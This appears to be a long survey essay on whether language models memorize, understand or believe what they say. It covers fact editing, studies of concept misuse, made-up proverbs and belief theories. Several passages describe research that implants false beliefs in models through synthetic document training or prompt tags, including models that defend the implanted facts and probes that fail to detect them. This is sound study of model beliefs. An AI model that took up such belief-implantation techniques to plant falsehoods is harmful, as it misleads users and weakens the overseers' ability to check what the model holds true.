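But the edited facts remained tied to particular words. About 2% of the new wordings retrieved none of the changed rows, and these accounted for half of the failures on new wordings. On questions that combine several facts, the method was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning, but only about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly. Cai and colleagues explain that writing out the steps can produce the words that retrieve the changed rows. The model may therefore need to write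 the relevant name before it can use an edited fact in an inference.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers stored facts as vectors and added them to models' hidden states. Each vector mainly encoded the word to output, which became readable only in the last sixth of the network. The models could not use the stored facts as premises for yes/no questions, although they scored 0.94 when the facts were in the prompt. Cai and colleagues' edits clearly do more than this, but as with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show that the table held the original fact.

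*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states, instead of its tokens, to choose rows in a table. Models with two billion parameters and this table scored an average of 0.62 points higher than Engram across five benchmarks and 1.41 points higher than a model with no table. In principle, such a table could learn to use similar rows for "Diana" and "Princess of Wales" when both refer to the same person. Engram would have to learn similar contents for separate rows to get the same effect.

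### Why studies disagree about layers

Studies place phrases and facts in very different layers.

| What the model did | Model | Layers that mattered most | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete an idiom | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | First ten | Haviv and colleagues zeroed MLP neurons |
| Recite passages and quotations | OLMo-2 7B, 32 layers | 23–25 | Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions |
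| Recall a fact about an entity | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Around 15, at the name | Meng and colleagues restored hidden states |
| Answer simple questions after training on direct statements | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | Middle | Zhang and colleagues reset layers |
| Answer simple questions after training on indirect text | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | Lowest third | Zhang and colleagues reset layers |
| Predict text with the help of a phrase table | 12-layer model | 2 | Cheng and colleagues tried the table in each layer |

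Meng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree about where facts are located, mostly because they label the layers differently. Meng and colleagues place facts in the middle layers, and Zhang and colleagues place them in the lower ones. Layer 15 of 48, which Meng and colleagues count as a middle layer, is only about a third of the way up, at the edge of what Zhang and colleagues count as the lowest third.

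The difference between idioms and longer passages is larger, but the task and the method can explain much of it. To complete an idiom, a model has to recognize a few words and supply one more. Damage to the early layers can prevent this, although the paraphrase test by Oh and colleagues suggests that this damage also disrupts ordinary processing. Damage to the upper layers mostly makes the right word less likely, but even small drops in probability add up over a 48-token passage, and a single wrong token can lead to errors in the rest.

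Merullo and colleagues also chose layers where they could reduce recitation without harming other abilities too much. This criterion probably favors late layers, because damage to early layers affects all the layers after them. Their choice therefore shows where editing works well, but not necessarily where the model stores the passages.

Cheng and colleagues' result has a similar limitation, because it shows where a lookup is most useful, not where ordinary models store phrases. The lookup worked better at layer 2 than at layer 1, probably because the gate needs some context, and it helped less in deeper layers. This fits with how ordinary models recognize idioms and names early. The placement in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash isn't evidence either way, since DeepSeek chose those layers to balance memory use during training.

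Zhang and colleagues find co-occurrence in the middle layers, while other studies find word pairs in the first few, and this difference is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the words in a pair like "school district" are adjacent, whereas "Andoria" and "Copperton" usually have other words between them, so the model needs attention to connect them. Another is that resetting layers shows where further training changed the model, which may differ from where the model stored similar associations in its original training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

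Saynova and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by applying the same causal tracing to recalled facts and generic text, but generic text is not the same as memorized phrases. A better test would apply one method at every layer of one model, to memorized phrases and facts that are equally common in its training data. Merullo and colleagues measured recitation and closed-book recall after the same edit, but they report both results only for layers 23 to 25.

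## What the distinction implies for claims of understanding

The experiments on training and editing mostly tested single facts, such as the capital of an invented country. But when people say that a language model understands something, they usually mean a concept, such as irony or Nash equilibrium. Stored text can be even more misleading with concepts, because most have a standard definition that textbooks and encyclopedias repeat in similar words. A model could learn to recite the definition of a haiku much as it learns to complete an idiom. Someone who understands the concept can also write a haiku about a new subject, tell haikus from other short poems and supply a missing line.

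### Why exams work for people

Teachers rarely check all of these abilities. If a student defines a haiku correctly, teachers assume the student has the other abilities too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions this assumption requires in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

They start with the set of all strings that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and it is small, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of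 questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, only a person who has understood the concept can answer all of the questions in S correctly.

Models may have a different set of interpretations of a concept, F_l, than people do. Suppose, as an invented example, that people all think a haiku's syllable pattern is either 5-7-5 or 5-8-5. Asking them for the definition separates those who understand from those who don't. A model might recite 5-7-5 but accept any three-line poem about nature as a haiku. It would pass the same question, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that it understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

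"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can make the same mistakes. It would be enough for models to make only mistakes that people also make, even if they don't make all of them.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models meet this condition, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and used the definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to do three further tasks:

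- Classification: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- Generation: produce an example under given constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: change an example so that it does or does not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

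| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports classification errors at twice these values, so that 1 stands for guessing, and its overall rate for classification is therefore 0.55.

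A model that fails in this way might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no consistent idea. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the response was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in only 1.5%. These contradictions are a problem for the framework itself, because if a model accepts a poem as a haiku in one query and rejects it in another, no single function f describes its interpretation.

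The researchers also tried a more general procedure. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. In 31% of cases, the model either marked its own answer as incorrect or marked a deliberately wrong answer as correct. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer as incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands a concept can also mark its own mistakes as correct. But some disagreements may come from careless counting or an ambiguous question rather than a misunderstanding of the concept.

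### How much the failures prove

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. Students pass exams this way, so a correct definition is not a keystone for people either. The post also criticizes the paper for lacking a human baseline, although its author doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. That range is too low because the post halves the error rates for all three tasks, but the paper had doubled only the classification rates.

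The missing baseline matters most for psychological biases. Behavioral scientists labeled the classification examples, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Whether a stranger's story shows the sunk cost fallacy is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. That explanation doesn't apply to game theory, where the researchers could check generated examples automatically.

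Mancoridis and colleagues address the first objection by making the keystone harder. They required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before they tested it on ten more. This improved the results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten right. If errors are independent, a model with 95% accuracy would do that only about 60% of the time.

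The study therefore gives good evidence that these models could define concepts they could not reliably use, but it doesn't show that they had stored the definitions as strings. A model can compose a new definition and still fail to apply it, just as the models trained on invented biographies could give a birth month but could not classify it as even or odd. To test for stored strings, researchers could compare definitions common in the training data with equally good ones that never appeared there.

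All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on a related task. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with similar ones. The models had to judge whether each definition was correct.

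Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to recognize the correct definitions almost perfectly, since the models had probably trained on the standard, and to miss many of the false ones. Instead, all five models were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting correct ones. Most of them looked for faults or even invented some, but Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

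If the models had stored the standard's wording, it didn't help them much here. Their success with the false definitions is also hard to interpret. One altered definition describes an ontology as a "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". A model could reject this because the words don't normally go together, without knowing what an ontology is. A definition with one phrase deleted may only be vaguer than the original, rather than false. The experiment tests how models judge definitions, not whether they can use the terms, so it can't show whether the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found has closed.

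### Completing an idiom and knowing what it means

Idioms allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test separately whether a model has stored the words and whether it knows the meaning. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) did this with a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They counted an idiom as memorized if the model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". They filtered out idioms with easily guessed endings, as Haviv and colleagues had done.

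To test comprehension, researchers asked each model to choose an idiom's meaning from five options. Two of the wrong options resembled the idiom's wording and two resembled its real meaning. The model had to choose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the four models.

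| Language | GPT-4o, memorized | GPT-4o, not memorized | Qwen2.5-32B, memorized | Qwen2.5-32B, not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 77.6 |
| Chinese | 93.4 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Korean | 83.3 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| Turkish | 85.9 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 44.4 |

Every model did better on memorized idioms in every language, but memorization may not be the cause. A common idiom and explanations of it both appear more often in the training text, so a model can learn the words from the idiom's uses and the meaning from the explanations.

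Exceptions to the averages show that a model can memorize an idiom without reliably identifying its meaning. Qwen2.5-32B could complete the Turkish idioms in the memorized group but failed the test of meaning for almost half of them. Conversely, GPT-4o chose the right meaning for nine in ten of the English idioms that it could not complete.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the models work out such meanings from the words. Each model rated how easily one could infer an idiom's meaning from its parts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave higher ratings to the idioms it got right. GPT-4o's ratings in English averaged 2.69 for the idioms it got right and 2.09 for the others. But the researchers showed the models the correct meaning before asking for the rating, and a model may rate a meaning as easier to infer if it already associates that meaning with the idiom. A model that can't complete an idiom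 may also have learned its meaning from a dictionary entry in its training data.

Two results give better evidence that models can infer meanings. An example sentence improved accuracy in all the models, and in the model whose results the paper shows in detail, it helped most in Korean and Turkish. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model related to Qwen2.5-32B, did better in all six languages when it reasoned before answering. Neither the example sentence nor the reasoning adds the idiom to the model's memory. But the test only required models to choose the right meaning from five options, which is easier than explaining it.

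### Proverbs that nobody had ever said

An invented proverb removes the doubt about whether the phrase was in the model's training data. In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, would explain almost any made-up saying if they added the word "meaning" to the search. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the system explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) quotes a Wired report in which the system called "a loose dog won't surf" a playful way of saying that something is unlikely to happen. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", which the system interpreted as a saying about the powerlessness of well-meaning people against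 large, destructive events.

These explanations are as fluent as those of real proverbs, so fluency is no evidence that a model has stored a phrase. It is less clear whether they show a lack of understanding. *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (Orland, 2025) partly defends the system, treating the badger explanation as a workable reading based on the word "lick" and the old blood sport of badger baiting. A person guessing at the sentence's meaning might well give the same answer.

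The system's interpretation was reasonable, but it got a fact about English wrong by presenting that interpretation as the established meaning of a real saying. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, makes a similar distinction for text that models write. It counts an expression that doesn't exist as a hallucination, but a real expression with the wrong meaning as an ordinary error. The first kind of mistake is a failure to recognize what is unfamiliar. Many models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, but the Bielik models rarely acted on it, and something similar may have happened here.

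Not all chatbots respond this way. In Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, a journalist tested three of them with a made-up phrase about mustard. ChatGPT made up a history for it. Gemini replied that it was "not a standard or defined idiom" but interpreted it as a joke about having an ace up one's sleeve. Claude replied immediately that it was not an idiom. Gemini's answer is arguably the most useful because it separates what is known about the phrase from what can be inferred. One phrase is not enough to rank the chatbots, and their answers can change with each new version.

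### Connecting words to scenes

A model that interprets a new proverb is still only relating words to other words. Many philosophers think that understanding a word also requires a connection to the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this connection symbol grounding in 1990. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how such connections develop during training and whether co-occurrence explains them.

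They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what is happening, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model could not see that the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book" were the same word. The researchers then tested 100 nouns in new contexts. If a child has asked for a new book and says "I love this", the model should expect the spoken "book" more than if the child had asked for a toy. They measured

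grounding gain = average of log [ P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | other scene) ]

If the matching scene raises the probability of "book" from 0.02 to 0.20, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

In transformers, the gain rose throughout training. At first, it was larger for words whose two tokens had often appeared in the same stretch of training text, but this relationship peaked early and then weakened. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the relationship strengthened throughout training while the gain stayed small. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers first learn which tokens appear together and later learn something richer.

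The relationship may also have weakened because all 100 nouns were common, and after enough training the model had seen even the least common of them so often that differences in their counts stopped mattering. This could be true even if the model had learned each connection from co-occurrence. The frequency effect for national capitals may have disappeared in Qwen3 for the same reason. How the model uses the connection is better evidence that it has more than a table of counts. A group of attention heads in the middle layers carries information from the scene to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. When the researchers switched these heads off, the average surprisal of the correct word rose from 4.77 to 5.62. When they switched off the same number of random heads, it was 4.76.

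The notes are themselves text, and Wu and colleagues call this setup a proxy for grounding, so they repeated the experiment with photographs, using an image encoder that had never trained on text. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker. A model that trains on pictures can evidently link words to what the pictures show, but we can't infer from this whether a model that trains only on text has anything comparable.

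*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and models name for abstract concepts. Models relied on verbal associations much more than people did, and larger models did not match people more closely. But in two Gemma 3 models, some sparse autoencoder features tracked grounding better than the models' own ratings did. The models' answers may therefore understate what they represent internally.

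### What a memorized phrase is worth

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable, and a clever octopus taps the line. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of the people. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never learned what a bear or a stick is.

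On this view, neither a memorized phrase nor a factual association learned from text is evidence of understanding, even if the association works in every wording and inference. The models that trained on the indirect passages about Andoria would understand no more about capitals than those that trained on the direct ones. The view's weak point is its prediction about the bear, since current chatbots can give sensible advice in such an emergency. A defender can reply that their training text contains a great deal of advice about bears, which the messages on the octopus's cable did not. The dispute then depends on how far a model can go beyond its training text, which is again a question about memorization. The original argument does not cover models that also train on images.

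In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that understanding comes in several kinds and that researchers can look for signs of them inside a model. In their view, a model has conceptual understanding if it forms an internal feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorized cases with a mechanism that generates them, as when a network that has memorized sums learns a procedure for addition.

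A phrase that a model can only recite would satisfy none of these. But the same phrase could contribute to conceptual understanding if the model connects it to other expressions of the same idea. When Gemma 2-2B reaches the end of "That was a piece of cake", its hidden state resembles the one for "That was easy", a modest sign of such a connection. The neuron for Barack Obama that responds to misspellings of his name is another such sign. But this approach depends on interpreting components correctly, and the disputes over knowledge neurons and causal tracing show how difficult that is. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, so a model may have a principled mechanism and still answer from a stored case.

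A third view is that flexible use is enough for understanding, whatever happens inside the system. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, the guest in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, holds that understanding requires no subjective awareness. He and his colleagues are working on a common benchmark for degrees of understanding in people and machines. Counterfactual questions would suit such a benchmark. The essay *Understanding understanding* gives the example of a bicycle without a chain, where the pedals would still turn but the back wheel would not. Someone who has only memorized the names of the parts could not work that out.

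If flexible use is the standard, reciting a definition is only one of the many things that understanding requires. It is weak evidence when the definition is common, because a model could produce it without being able to do anything else with the concept. By this standard, the models in the potemkin study partly understood many of the concepts, and o3-mini was at least consistent about them. Critics object that a large enough lookup table could pass any test of use. The same essay describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, which treats understanding as a form of compression that explains more with less. This account would exclude the table because a table of memorized answers doesn't compress anything.

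People rely on stored phrases too, and all three views have to allow for that. Kim and colleagues cite research from 1980 according to which people typically retrieve fixed expressions from memory, and few English speakers could say why "kick the bucket" means "die". Hendrick (2026), in *Is Understanding Just "Remembering in Disguise"?*, discusses a paper in which the psychologist John Sweller and colleagues go further and argue that understanding is itself the result of a particular kind of memorization. A beginner has to hold the terms, signs and rules of an equation in mind separately, while an expert remembers them as one unit and can solve the equation at a glance.

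This reply rebuts the claim that stored phrases prove a model doesn't understand, but it doesn't show that storing phrases is enough for understanding. In Hendrick's example, a student can list all the facts about the First World War without being able to say why any of them mattered, because the student hasn't learned how they are related. Such students are common enough that teachers set essay questions as well as vocabulary tests. It is unknown how much worse the models are than these students, but giving students the same 32 concepts and tasks would be a straightforward way to find out.

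## What the distinction implies for claims of belief

A model that has stored a sentence may not believe what it says, even though a belief can concern a single fact, while understanding usually concerns a whole concept. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, but a model could store one of them as a string and perhaps have no attitude to that proposition.

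To compare the accounts of belief, we can imagine a model that correctly completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". It gives the same completion when "is" becomes "is not", so its negation ratio is close to 1. It can't answer questions about which country lies north of Burundi, or which country a driver would reach by going south from Kigali, Rwanda's capital. A model that had only memorized phrases would behave roughly this way, though the models trained on direct statements about Andoria did better.

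### Three accounts of belief

On a representational account, people believe something if they have a mental representation of it that plays the right role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept most of this view. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days and then recalls it during a video about molluscs. To believe this, Kai must both store the representation and be able to use it in inferences and plans.

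Something in the Burundi model produces the right word, but the model apparently can't use it to work out where a road leads. On this account, the model lacks the belief, unless it also represents the fact in a usable form that these prompts don't elicit.

Philosophers disagree about how beliefs are represented. If beliefs are like sentences, someone who changes one has to infer what else must change. If they are like a map, changing one automatically changes others, just as moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else. Edited models look more like a list of sentences. When Niu and colleagues changed a country's capital, the reverse statement, which says what country the city is the capital of, usually stayed the same.

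On a dispositional account, internal structure matters only because of the behavior it produces. A person who believes something tends to agree with it, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it when making plans. The Burundi model has little more than a disposition to complete one sentence. This account faces a difficulty because behavior also depends on other beliefs and desires. A Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to show it, and a model's prompt or training may likewise keep it from saying what it otherwise would.

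In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel broadens this account to include dispositions to think and feel in certain ways. This version is harder to apply to models, because nobody knows whether they feel anything. Still, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents (programs that use a language model to pursue goals) can have both.

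The third account, interpretationism, attributes beliefs and desires to a system if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. If the Burundi model believed the fact, it should avoid "Burundi" after "is not". The hypothesis that it has stored a string predicts its answers better, so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute the belief.

### One number behind sixteen answers

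Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned interpretationism into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers then inferred one number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For yes/no decisions they assumed

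log-odds of "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of z)

where α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. If α is 0 and β is 2, for example, a z of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of "yes" and a z of 0.8 gives 94%. The simple form matters because a single number could encode any behavior at all if the formula were flexible enough.

For the most capable models, the value of z inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking 80–95% of pairs correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful term for describing highly capable models, at least in such settings.

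These judgments were about situations described in the prompt, so the results don't show whether a model believes a fact from its training data. A model that based every answer on one shallow cue in a patient's record could also score well. An interpretationist might accept that such a model has a belief, though a badly founded one.

### Does the word "belief" mislead?

The Burundi sentence comes from a well-known sceptical argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not itself a fact that anyone could know. A model also predicts that Frodo returned to the Shire in the same way as it predicts that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, although only the second is a fact about the real world.

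The rhyme shows that a system can predict a word without knowing a fact, but not that every prediction works this way. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans became able to track the truth partly as a result. A model might similarly come to track the truth because this helps it predict text. The Andoria experiment supports the objection to some extent, because the model was trained to predict the next word in both versions of the text, yet it could use the facts much better after training on one of them.

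In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, rather than what models fundamentally are. People ordinarily use the word for creatures that can find things out, and a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan adds that the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. Many chatbots can now examine images and search the web, so the argument applies less to them than to the systems of 2022. It still applies to the Burundi model, which can only continue text.

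### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. These incentives don't work on language models, but researchers can read the models' hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth that the model uses to mark statements as true or false and to produce its output. They set four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees.

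| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in France" counts as true |
| Coherence | The marks respect logic and stay the same when the wording changes | "Paris is not in France" counts as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the marks works across subjects | A method that works for cities also works for numbers |
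| Use | The marks help determine what the model writes | If researchers switch "Umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella for rain |

No standard is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes were highly accurate, but the data contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether words usually occur together would fail in a similar way, since adding "not" hardly changes which words appear.

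Coherence has the opposite weakness, because properties other than truth can also satisfy it, such as being true and easy to verify. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the hidden-state direction separating true from false statements about cities can differ between affirmative and negated statements. This makes a single "truth direction" harder to rely on, though it doesn't prove that models lack beliefs.

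The standards apply to how a model represents truth in general, rather than to one fact. If the Burundi model treated every fact the same way, any representation behind its answers could be accurate for affirmative statements but still fail the standards of coherence and use.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Knowledge requires more than belief, since a belief can be false. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The last column applies them to the Burundi model.

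| Definition | A model knows p if p is true and | Burundi model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that contradicts p | No |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of p, and reasoning or a source in its training data supports p | Possibly |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in its store of knowledge | Yes, if every output counts as stored knowledge |
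| Intellectual virtue | It believes p only because it aims at the truth | No |
| Predictive belief | It probably believes p and the relevant consequences of p | No |

The second verdict is surprising. For this definition, Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing p if it is more confident of p than of the alternatives. The Burundi model ranks "Burundi" above every other country after "is", and a training document containing that sentence could justify the belief. But their test of belief seems too weak, since the model gives the same answer after "is not".

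A justified belief can also be true only by luck, which is a familiar problem for defining knowledge as justified true belief. In a case that Fierro and colleagues describe, John sees a dog, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one hidden from view, so he is right by luck. A model that guesses Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her Swedish-sounding name is in a similar position. The definition based on intellectual virtue tries to exclude such luck by requiring a belief to be true because of how the believer arrived at it.

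The first definition may be too strict, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. The model correctly answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but answered "no" when asked whether mammals lay eggs. The researchers conclude that it does not know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, though it does by the second and the fifth. But many people who know about platypuses would give the same answers, because they would take the question about mammals laying eggs to be about mammals in general.

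Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% thought that language models know things and 54% thought they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% thought they do and 31% thought they don't. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in theory. Part of the disagreement was about the definition of knowledge, since philosophers tended to reject defining it as true belief, while about half of the computer scientists accepted that definition. Models have also improved a great deal since this 2024 survey.

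### Models that defend false facts

If a model already has the right answer, teaching it a wrong one is a stricter test of belief than teaching it about an invented country. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts of varying plausibility. One was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

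- Prompting: another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Weight editing: they split the false story into single statements and changed the model's weights for each.
- Training on documents: they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web documents.

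Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the false facts by giving them tasks that didn't mention those facts. For the cake fact, a model might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After prompting or document training, the models usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, except on some tasks involving the most implausible facts. Weight editing mostly failed to produce such answers.

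In one test, they then told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, while prompted models often gave it up. Longer reasoning, even at around 1,200 tokens, made little difference to a document-trained Qwen3-32B. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

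The prompted models show that drawing the right consequences is not enough for belief. A person who supposes something for the sake of argument also draws its consequences, but drops the supposition when asked what is really true. The success of document training also fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which varied text made facts easier to use. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the false facts affected other tasks.

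Document training worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It therefore had only some of the dispositions of a believer.

The evidence from hidden states is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary questions with true and false answers. For most false facts implanted by prompting or documents, the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. The prompted models often abandoned these implanted facts when challenged, so the probe evidently missed something that matters for belief.

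A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted and 20 other facts left alone. The researchers trained probes to find any direction that separated true from false on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts from document training, but missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text.

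### Believing whatever the prompt asserts

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact that appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by the fact in its tag, and tested it on facts it had not seen. A response counted as belief if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But the model gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

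Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning the prompt, and its belief rate rose on several tests. But this training made the measure less trustworthy, because it taught the model to do what the measure counts as belief. They therefore translated the model's intermediate hidden states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much less often than in the original model. The drop is consistent with belief, but the model might instead have learned not to assess statements in the tag. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes something.

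### Facts that a model has but doesn't state

Conversely, a model can have a fact but fail to state it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, meaning that they could supply them when given the original passage, but they often couldn't recall them without it. Even when they could reason first, they failed on 11–12% of the facts. Reasoning helped most where recall was worst, improving Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for popular ones.

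Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of the tongue. People in this state still believe what they can't yet say, and they often recall it by thinking about where they learned it. Reasoning seems to help models recall these facts rather than infer them, because the facts required only one step and reasoning helped much less with facts that the models had not encoded. Whether a model produces a sentence is therefore only weak evidence of whether it believes what the sentence says.

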